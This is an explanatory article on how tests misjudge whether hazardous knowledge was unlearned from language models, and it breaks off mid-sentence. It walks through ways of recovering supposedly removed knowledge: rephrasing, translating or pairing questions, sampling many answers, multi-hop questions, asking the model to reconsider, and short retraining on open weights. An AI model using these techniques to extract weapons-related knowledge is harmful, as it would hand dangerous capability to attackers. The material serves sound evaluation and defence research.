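# Wrong verdicts on machine unlearning: how tests misjudge whether hazardous knowledge was removed from a language model

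## What does it mean to say a model has unlearned something, and how can that verdict be wrong?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. The idea first drew attention because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand that companies delete their data, and a language model can memorise parts of its training text. Safety researchers later applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network.

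Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal) can bring it out. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that attackers may put the information back by finetuning, which is a short round of further training. They argue that unlearning is a stronger protection because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model no longer has.

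That argument works only if the knowledge is really gone, which has to be tested. A test can wrongly pass a model that still contains knowledge a better extraction method could recover, or wrongly fail a model that had lost the knowledge until the test itself put it back.

### What the model should have become

The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. The base model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model afterward.

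In principle, the perfect way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this the best approach by definition, but often intractable because training a large model is so expensive. The retrained model is called the reference model, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses it to define unlearning formally. If p* is the distribution of the reference model's answers and D measures the distance between distributions, then unlearning means finding the model whose distribution p minimizes D(p, p*).

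Under this definition, an unlearned model should match the reference model's score on the forget set, which need not be zero. A model that never read a particular virology paper may still answer some questions correctly by guessing or by reasoning from the ordinary biology that everyone wants it to keep.

For hazardous knowledge, another obstacle besides cost is that nobody has a list of the training documents that contain it. Li and colleagues used biology papers from the PubMed database and documents on cyberattacks from the code-hosting site GitHub as a stand-in. To build a true reference model, a developer would have to find and remove every relevant document from the original training data, then pay for the whole training run again. So evaluators of large models usually have to judge a score without knowing what the same model would have scored if it had been trained without those documents.

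The names for these models vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call the model before unlearning the "reference model". In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the model trained only on the retain set the "retain model".

### Two methods: RMU and NPO

Two methods recur throughout the experiments. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. It pushes the activations on forget text towards a random vector, so that later layers can make little of them, and holds the activations on retain text close to those of the base model. With h for the activations at the chosen layer, u for a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and c and α for adjustable constants, RMU minimises the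 average of

‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(retain text) − h_base(retain text)‖²

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, works on the model's answers instead. It lowers the probability p_new of each forget-set answer relative to the probability p_base that the base model gave it, by minimising the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_base)^β)

where β is a positive constant. The push fades once an answer has become improbable, whereas the older method of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, keeps pushing and soon reduces the model to gibberish.

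Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers aim to remove knowledge or suppress it. Removal takes the knowledge out of the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model, while suppression leaves it there but keeps it out of ordinary answers. In their scheme, NPO is meant to remove knowledge and RMU to suppress it. But the same survey discusses findings that many removal methods may work like suppression in practice. Li and colleagues themselves note that RMU changes only three layers of the model and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

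### The measuring tools

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. A public test of weapons knowledge would be a hazard, so they asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the hazardous knowledge, and left out anything sensitive or export-controlled. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Copies of the benchmark differ slightly because the maintainers dropped some biology and cybersecurity questions in April 2024, according to the project's README, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

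WMDP is only a proxy for dangerous capability. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also checked the proxy with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, had similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one method.

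Each WMDP question has four options. Usually, a program checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next piece of text and counts that letter as the answer, so the evaluator doesn't read a written answer.

Unlearning must also leave the rest of the model alone, and for that most studies use Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with the same four-option format and the same way of scoring. After good unlearning the WMDP score should fall towards 25%, which is what blind guessing earns, and the MMLU score should hardly move. RMU came close to that pattern on all three models that Li and colleagues tried:

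| Model | WMDP-Bio, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The MMLU average hides some local damage. Zephyr-7B's scores dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set.

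Neither benchmark supplies a reference model. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes one easy to produce by using invented knowledge. Its dataset consists of biographies of 200 fictional authors, which the language model GPT-4 wrote as 20 question-and-answer pairs per author. An experimenter finetunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the model could have learned about them only from the finetuning, producing a reference model takes just one more finetuning run, with the authors to be forgotten left out.

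TOFU also measures forgetting more thoroughly than a letter count does. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to five false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer, adjusted for length. A model that has stopped reciting the original sentence but still favours the true answer will have a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none gave effective unlearning. However, this control makes the test less realistic. Facts a model learned in one short finetuning run may be easier or harder to remove than facts scattered through its original training, so a result on TOFU doesn't automatically transfer to virology.

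### Correcting a score for guessing

A raw score on a four-option test is awkward to read, because zero knowledge earns about 25%. Suppose that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score s is then k + 0.25 × (1 − k), and solving for k gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Feng and colleagues quote a result from Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before RMU and 29.9% after it. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers the model knew was (0.644 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 52.5%, before unlearning and (0.299 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 6.5%, afterwards. On this estimate, unlearning cut what the model could show by about seven-eighths, although the raw scores make it look as if it cut the model's knowledge by only a little over half.

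The 6.5% is too large for luck to explain. On 1,273 questions, pure guessing has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a guesser will nearly always score between 22.5% and 27.5%. A score of 29.9% is four standard errors above chance.

The formula crudely assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will get half of such questions right, and the formula will count part of that score as full knowledge. The options may also contain clues that let a model score above 25% without any hazardous knowledge. So k is best read as a rough conversion. If a reference model's score is available, it is a better zero point than 25%.

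### Four claims of rising strength

"The model has unlearned it" can mean at least four different things:

1. The model does not answer plain questions about the material.
2. It also resists clever prompts, including ones that a computer has searched for automatically.
3. It also resists retraining within a stated budget, such as a given number of examples or hours of computing.
4. The information is absent from its weights.

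Which of these claims a developer needs to establish depends on the threat model, which specifies who might try to recover the knowledge and what access and resources they would have. A member of the public using a chat window could disprove only the first two claims. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model, so the third claim matters too. The fourth is the hardest to establish because it sets no limit on the attacker's resources, and a better attempt might succeed where earlier ones failed.

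The tests in *The WMDP Benchmark* support the four claims unevenly. The evidence for the first is good, since three unlearned models scored not far above chance on thousands of questions. The evidence for the second is thin. Li and colleagues ran an automated prompt search against Yi-34B on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search got answers from the base model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The contrast is striking, but it rests on two questions and one kind of attack. They placed the third claim outside their threat model, arguing that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last, just before deployment. On the fourth, they reported that simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could barely beat chance, which is some evidence of removal, but they conceded that RMU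 may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

Strong evidence for the first claim can be weak evidence for the fourth. Suppose two models both score 26% on WMDP-Bio. One is a true reference model, which never saw the material. The other still has every fact in its weights, but unlearning has disrupted how it gets from the question to the answer. An evaluator can't tell them apart by this score. As an invented example, say that 99% of models with the knowledge removed would score near chance, and so would 95% of models with the knowledge well suppressed. A near-chance score then multiplies the odds of removal against suppression by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of removal from 50% to about 51%.

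Asking more questions of the same kind won't help, because a larger sample only measures the first claim more precisely. Maini and colleagues make a related point that a model's refusal to answer questions about a person doesn't prove that the information is gone. They also warn that a method may change the model's output only near one particular wording, which they call "a false promise of unlearning". Telling the two models apart requires a test on which they would behave differently, such as a short retraining. In the case that Feng and colleagues quote, retraining on five examples from the retain set raised the score from 29.9% back up to 62.4%, though such a recovery needs careful interpretation.

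Researchers disagree about which claim on the list a developer has to meet. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data-protection law may require real removal. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. They distinguish this from behavioural suppression and from weakening the internal representations, and argue that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Much of the disagreement seems to be about who holds the weights. If the public can reach a model only through a company's servers, the first two claims may well be enough. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control what anyone does to them, and Shankar and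 colleagues have the stronger argument.

### False success and false failure

A verdict on unlearning is wrong when it doesn't match the state of the model, and there are two ways for that to happen.

| | Verdict: the knowledge was removed | Verdict: the knowledge remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can still recover the knowledge from the model** | False success | Correct verdict |
| **The model no longer has the knowledge** | Correct verdict | False failure: the test supplied, leaked or guessed the answer |

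False success is the error behind the example of the two models with the same score. The evaluator asks in only one way, doesn't get the answer, and concludes that the model no longer has the knowledge. In a false failure, the model gives the right answer, but not from its memory of the forget set. The prompt may have supplied the information, or a retraining exercise may have taught it again. Both are cases of information injection, in which the test itself puts knowledge into the model or the prompt. The wording of the options may also have made the answer easy to guess. False success can lead to the release of a dangerous model, and false failure can lead a developer to abandon a method that worked.

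The table does not settle the intermediate case in which the facts are still in the weights but extracting them would take more computing than any plausible attacker has. In that case, a verdict of "resists retraining within this budget" is correct, while a verdict of "absent from the weights" is a false success, even though the model and the evidence are the same. Whether a verdict is wrong therefore depends on its specific claim, and if a report gives only "unlearned" as its verdict, readers cannot tell whether it is wrong.

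Papers on unlearning also use the term "false positive", which can mean either error, depending on what the test is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues test for leftover knowledge, much as a medical test looks for a disease, so for them a false positive is a wrong finding that unlearning failed. An author who tests for successful unlearning would use the same term for a model wrongly passed as clean. Calling the first error a "false failure" and the second a "false success" avoids this ambiguity.

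## Why can a low score on a hazardous-knowledge test hide knowledge that is still there?

When a test only asks questions, the score depends on how the evaluator words them, how many answers they draw and how they turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Changing one of these choices can double a model's score without changing its weights, so a score near 25% may reflect the test as much as the model.

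### Two ways to score the same question

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they give every possible next token a probability. Feng and colleagues set out two reasonable rules for turning those probabilities into an answer to a multiple-choice question. Letter scoring, the usual rule on WMDP and MMLU, picks

the letter ℓ among A, B, C and D with the highest Pr(ℓ | question and options)

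Under text scoring, the program shows only the question and checks how probable the model finds the wording of each option. A long answer has a low total probability simply because it has many tokens, so the rule averages over the |a| tokens of each answer a and picks

the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) · log Pr(a | question)

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens instead of averaging them, which favours short options. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.1 in a two-token option and 0.3 in a six-token option. The sum favours the short option (−4.6 against −7.2), while the average favours the long one (−1.2 against −2.3), so the same model gets different marks on the same question.

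Letter scoring requires a model to know the fact, read the four options, match one of them to what it knows and turn that match into a letter. The program then picks the most probable of the four letters, even if all four are improbable. Suppose an unlearned model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20%, 0.21%, 0.19% and 0.22%, and the rest of the probability goes to nonsense tokens. The right answer is B, but the program records D and counts the fact as forgotten. The same model might still give the tokens in the right answer's text a typical probability of 30%, against 10% for those in the wrong answers, and text scoring would mark it correct.

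An unlearning method can lower a multiple-choice score without removing the knowledge if it disrupts only the model's ability to match a fact to the correct answer letter. NPO is prone to this when the forget set consists of multiple-choice questions, because it lowers the probability of the answers in that set, and those answers may be just the letters.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used twelve methods to unlearn biosecurity text from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One method, NPO, pushed all four answer letters down to similarly low values. Another, RMU, kept them closer to their original values but changed their order. Under letter scoring, the two methods looked about equally successful, with the NPO model scoring 28% and the RMU model 27%.

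The difference appeared when Fan and colleagues asked for written answers and had another model judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The base model passed on 70% of questions, the RMU model on 16% and the NPO model on 2%. The RMU model therefore kept nearly a quarter of the base model's score, even though its multiple-choice score was slightly lower than the NPO model's. Without a reference model, it's hard to say how much of the 16% was guesswork. The NPO model's 2% may not mean the knowledge was removed either, because the model tended to write gibberish and may have lost the ability to answer at all.

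Text scoring can also mislead, because a model may give a familiar phrase a high probability whether or not it answers the question. The two scoring rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. When Feng and colleagues retrained NPO models, the letter score recovered but the text score did not.

### Harmless changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warned early on about question wording. They used only coherent English questions on each benchmark's topic, the kind an ordinary user might type, and excluded deliberate attacks. On TOFU, they combined a question about an author in the forget set and a question about an author in the retain set in one prompt. The reference model, as it should, invented an answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second.

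Thaker and colleagues also tested ECO, from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier checks each prompt for forget-set material, and if it detects any, ECO corrupts the prompt's numerical form before the model processes it. In the example they print, the classifier let the double question through and the model named both authors, so asking two questions at once brought out knowledge that the benchmark counted as forgotten. Across the full set of pairs, though, ECO tended to corrupt the whole prompt, which lost the retained answer too.

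On WMDP, the classifier in the first version of ECO relied on the word "college", which has nothing to do with biology. The testing software puts a stock phrase naming the subject before each question, and the retain subjects often had "college" in their names. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier sorted only 37% of prompts correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

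They also built a deliberately silly solution to TOFU, a filter that withholds an answer if the question or answer contains the name of a forget-set author. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the answers it was meant to block and left the retained answers intact, even though the underlying model still contained the information about every author.

Some of their other results show damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. When they replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term common in the forget material, the RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28%. This drop doesn't show whether hazardous knowledge survived.

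In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) asked about the same facts but rephrased the WMDP questions, translated them, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. They tested models unlearned with RMU or with LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, and reported the most effective change for each model. On WMDP-Bio, translation raised the score of a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with LLMU from 3.0% to 37.4%.

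The starting score of 3% is far below chance because the model usually gave no usable answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions that each model answered, and dividing one figure by the other gives the share it answered:

| Llama-3-8B, WMDP-Bio | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, plain question | 3.0% | 59.4% | about 5% |
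| LLMU, translated | 37.4% | 48.6% | about 77% |
| RMU, plain question | 10.8% | 29.6% | about 36% |
| RMU, after five solved questions | 21.3% | 30.4% | about 70% |

The LLMU model had clearly kept some knowledge, and translation mainly made it answer more often. The RMU model's score nearly doubled too, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed around 30%, only a little above chance. Its gain is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, although the two results look like the same kind of failure in a table of percentage increases.

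The starting scores were low partly because, for the models they trained themselves, Doshi and Stickland looked for a version that scored below 20%. A model that guessed because it didn't know the answers would score about 25% on four-option questions. To score below 20%, a model must often fail to answer or somehow avoid the right option, and neither shows that it lacks the knowledge.

### One answer or two hundred

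Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If unlearning has only made the right answer the second most probable, a greedy test won't reveal it, but a user who asks again may see it.

Suppose an answer leaks in a fraction p of samples. The probability that it appears at least once in k independent samples is

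1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A test that draws one sample would miss the same leak 98 times out of 100. A model that leaks 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean answers, so 100 clean answers rule out only leak rates above roughly 3%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a measure. For each question they drew 200 answers and counted the number c that gave the fact away. They then worked out the chance that k answers picked from the 200 would include at least one of those:

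leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On TOFU, with the small model Llama-3.2-1B and unrestricted random sampling, the averages over all questions were:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
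| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The last row makes the NPO row less alarming. The reference model had nothing to leak, yet its figure rose from 16.9% to 62.2% because it could guess correctly given enough attempts. In another example, from a benchmark of news articles, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the forget set also produced the right number, 669, within 64 attempts.

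A fairer measure is how far the unlearned model's score lies along the range from the reference model's score to the base model's. With one answer, NPO is (20.6 − 16.9) / (28.8 − 16.9), or 31%, of the way to the base model. With 128 answers, it is (74.5 − 62.2) / (88.6 − 62.2), or 47%, of the way. So repeated sampling revealed knowledge that a single answer missed, but much less than the jump from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests. BLUR-NPO stayed below the reference model at every number of answers, so this test gives no evidence that it kept the knowledge, though strong suppression could produce the same result.

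The leaks were also uneven. If every question had leaked in 20.6% of samples, eight answers would have exposed about 84% of the facts, but they exposed only 47.6%. Some facts must come out easily while others hardly ever do, so the formula above gives too high an estimate when it uses the average leak rate.

Sampling settings strongly affect how much leakage repeated sampling reveals. Top-p sampling restricts each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more samples, even at a high temperature (a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely). With p at 1.0, it rose even at a low temperature. A company that serves a model from its own computers can fix these settings to reduce leakage, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can change them.

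On WMDP, an evaluator would learn almost nothing from counting correct letters over repeated samples, because a blind guesser picks the right letter at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. Reisizadeh and colleagues also collected written answers and had a language model judge them. Their RMU version of Zephyr-7B leaked almost nothing when sampled with low randomness, but with high randomness it leaked more as the number of samples grew. The NPO version wrote gibberish and leaked nothing. The researchers had no reference model for WMDP, so they couldn't do the subtraction that makes the TOFU figures interpretable.

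How much a rare leak matters also depends on what leaks. A private address that appears once in 100 answers may already be a breach. But if someone looking for technical help gets one correct answer and 99 wrong ones, they still have to recognise the correct one, which takes expertise or some way of checking. For hazardous knowledge, a high leak@k shows that the model can still produce the information, but not that a novice could use it.

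### Reaching the fact by another route

Benchmarks mostly test for a fact with a direct question. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, tested for it through chains of related facts. Before any unlearning, they questioned Llama-3.1-8B about well-known people and stored its answers as a network of linked facts. They used this network to build questions that need one, two or three links, known as hops. Asking who wrote *The Shining* takes one hop, while asking who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance takes two, because the model has to get from the character to the book and from the book to Stephen King.

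After unlearning, the models still correctly answered an average of 20.1% of one-hop questions, 27.0% of two-hop questions and 33.9% of three-hop questions across twelve unlearning methods. The base model did worse on longer questions, scoring 98.6%, 97.2% and 84.1%, so the share of the original score that survived unlearning doubled, from about 20% on one-hop questions to about 40% on three-hop ones. Replacing a name in the middle of the chain with an alias raised accuracy on two-hop questions by 2.4 percentage points. Prompting the model to work step by step made almost no difference.

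Shah and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on comparing the model's activations on direct and two-hop questions. On direct questions, the model seems to identify the person mainly in its middle layers, where they think unlearning does most of its damage. On two-hop questions, it identifies the book in the early layers and the author later, so unlearning may leave part of this process intact.

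They did not run the test on WMDP. Their method needs a model that could discuss a subject reliably before unlearning, and models give inconsistent answers on specialist material such as unusual proteins or cyberattacks. We therefore don't yet know whether indirect questions recover hazardous knowledge as easily as they recover knowledge about Stephen King.

The effect on ordinary facts seems general. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) covers three models and six methods, and reports that forgotten facts leaked through other chains of reasoning. Some of these facts were easier to recover with multi-hop questions than with direct ones.

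*ShadowBench* (2026) shows that test scores can become misleading early in unlearning. When the researchers trained a model to forget facts about Elon Musk, the usual measure of word overlap with the original answers collapsed after a single pass through the training data. An indirect measure of whether the model still used his identity in its reasoning stayed near its maximum of 1.0, and fell only when the model's general abilities were breaking down. In a separate check, the researchers took 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Its accuracy dropped from 100% to 63%, which suggests that the model had relied on the name in its reasoning.

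*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can infer a fact that seems erased from related facts it still has. If a reference model trained without the hazardous data could make the same inference, a correct answer to an indirect question wouldn't show that unlearning had failed. A safety evaluator should still care, because the user gets the information either way.

### Asking the model to think again

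The simplest change is to continue the conversation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B questions from WMDP-Bio, then asked each model to reconsider its answer without saying whether the answer was right.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | 66.9% | 65.5% |
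| Llama, NPO with retain-set training | 25.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr, base model | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain-set training | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% |

The second row is about as clear a false success as a question-only test can reveal. After correction for guessing, the NPO model's score rose from 0.5% to 37% when it was asked to reconsider, compared with 56% for the base model. The request contained no biology, so the test can't have supplied the answers.

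The changed answers also rule out luck. The model changed 32.6% of its answers and its score rose by 27.4 percentage points, so at least 84% of the changed answers must have gone from wrong to right. Switching at random to one of the other three options would, on average, correct at most 33%.

Pan and Wang also tried telling the model when its first answer was wrong. Because that feedback is a clue, guessing alone would score 50%, with 25% right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% right on the second. The Llama NPO model reached 70.9%. When the program barred it from repeating its mistake, it chose correctly among the remaining three options 61% of the time, against 33% for chance. The RMU model chose correctly 37% of the time, so it showed little sign of hidden knowledge even with this feedback.

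That is only a limited point in RMU's favour. When told it was wrong, the Llama RMU model changed only 18% of its answers, while the NPO model changed nearly all of them. Pan and Wang suggest that RMU may have made the model's answers on this subject rigid without removing the knowledge. When they strengthened unlearning in GA (gradient ascent) and NPO models, recovery fell, but the models also changed their answers less often. If a model keeps its first answer regardless of the follow-up question, the evaluator can't use that question to find out whether the knowledge is still there.

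Llama models also recovered some accuracy after a few exchanges on an unrelated subject, even when those exchanges weren't in multiple-choice format. Zephyr's recovery depended more on the earlier questions having the same format as the test.

### What papers still report

Researchers have known about these problems since at least 2024, but they have been slow to change how they report results. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% relied on separate forget-set and retain-set questions, and that some judged forgetting on WMDP alone. Fan and colleagues catalogue twelve unlearning methods. The original papers tested seven of these for forgetting on WMDP, and used only multiple-choice questions on that benchmark.

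ECO brought WMDP accuracy close to 25% on all 68 models tested, from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, without changing their weights. Thaker and colleagues got a similar result with a simple classifier that filtered out WMDP questions before they reached the model. With this filter, the model scored 31.7% on WMDP-Bio, against 31.2% for RMU. In both cases the underlying model kept everything it had learned, and anyone who could run it without the filter could ask for that knowledge.

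Newer methods show the same pattern. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights and train small gates that turn down selected units inside the network. They claim the "strongest forgetting" on a task associated with WMDP and cite a score of 14.2% on economics. If those are ordinary four-option questions, that score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model can't merely be ignorant of economics. They acknowledge that the same knowledge may exist elsewhere in the network, and they separately try to recover it.

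Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) state the limits of their method more explicitly in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. The method compares each prompt with a stored library of forbidden topics and, when it finds a match, rotates the model's activations away from those topics. They report successful forgetting on TOFU and WMDP, but state that the content stays in the weights and that the method is for models served without public access to those weights.

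Turani and colleagues' TOFU results also show that comparing a model with a reference model doesn't solve the problem. TOFU's statistical test counts a p-value above 0.05 as a match with the reference model. When they used their method to make models forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, the p-value was 0.77 for a one-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for a three-billion-parameter model. Both models passed, even though their weights still held information about those authors.

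## Does a short retraining bring the knowledge back, and what does that prove?

When Pan and Wang prompted their RMU models to reconsider, the models mostly repeated their first answers, which is consistent with the knowledge being either missing or suppressed. A relearning test can reveal more because it changes the model itself. The evaluator briefly trains the unlearned model on chosen text, repeats the test questions, and compares the new score with those of the unlearned and base models.

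At each training step, a program takes a batch of text, calculates which changes to the weights would make that text more probable, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. The evaluator has to choose the text, the number of steps, the learning rate, and whether to change all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones.

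Anyone who has downloaded a model can do the same. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers of open-weight models can't restrict who uses them or filter their inputs and outputs. A relearning test is therefore the hardest of the common tests for a claim about open weights, and one of the most realistic. A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the unlearning after customers finetune the model, which an open-weight developer can't do to downloaded copies. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) concedes that its method doesn't survive full finetuning, but shows that a company selling finetuning as a service could reapply it after each customer's training run.

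### Ten samples of ordinary biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They took the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and trained an NPO version themselves. For comparison, they trained a third version to refuse questions on the hazardous topics, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common safety-training method. They then retrained all three with LoRA on between 5 and 1,000 text samples. The base model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

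| Model | Before retraining | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

In the second-hand version of this result quoted earlier, the RMU model reached 62.4% after retraining on five retain-set samples. The original table lists those samples as coming from the forget set, so they might have contained some of the answers.

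The retain-set column is better evidence, because the retain set excludes the forget material by definition. Retraining on ten of its samples restored about 92% of the accuracy the RMU model had lost. The model answered roughly 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, far more than ten samples could have taught it. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully.

RMU also resisted retraining less well than plain refusal training, after which the model regained about 80% of its lost accuracy from the same ten samples. The NPO model regained about two-thirds, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO had also done more damage, lowering the MMLU score from the base model's 58.1% to 52.1%.

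RMU damages some of the ordinary biology knowledge around its target. In the retain-set result, ten biology samples may have repaired that damage, which would let the model reason its way to some WMDP answers. Counting those answers would require a reference model that had never seen the forget set, and Łucki and colleagues didn't have one. But this repair can hardly explain the whole recovery. If it did, the reference model would also score about 62%, and WMDP-Bio would barely measure hazardous knowledge.

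Newer models behave similarly. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 38.9% to 61.0% on WMDP-Bio within 25 steps of retraining, against 64.8% before unlearning. The retraining samples came from WMDP-Bio itself, but not from the questions used for scoring. With the paper's own unlearning method, the score was 58.4% after 100 steps, which the paper describes as substantially suppressed. That score is still about 84% of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

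### Scoring the model on facts that the retraining leaves out

Quick recovery alone can't prove that the knowledge was still in the model, for two reasons. First, the retraining text may have taught the model the answers; evidence for this comes later. Second, nobody knows how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it, so there is no baseline for a result like "recovered in 50 steps". *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which the original training exactly excluded a dataset, yet a single step of retraining was enough for recovery.

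Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids both problems. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning worked, the final weights should look the same whichever year was correct, apart from the random variation of training. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning process, they require that

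I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they estimate it by experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a scoring part, V.
4. Retrain the model on T and test it on V.

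If unlearning only gave the model a general habit of withholding such facts, training on T should break the habit and bring back the facts in V too. If the facts are gone, training on T teaches the model only T, and it still has to guess on V. A score on V clearly above chance must therefore come from something still in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger used four kinds of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, WMDP questions, and the birth years of invented people. Many WMDP questions draw on the same information, so they filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. For each kind of fact, they trained on 628 facts and scored on another 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method that blocks a fact in only one format hasn't removed it.

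The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. They measured success as

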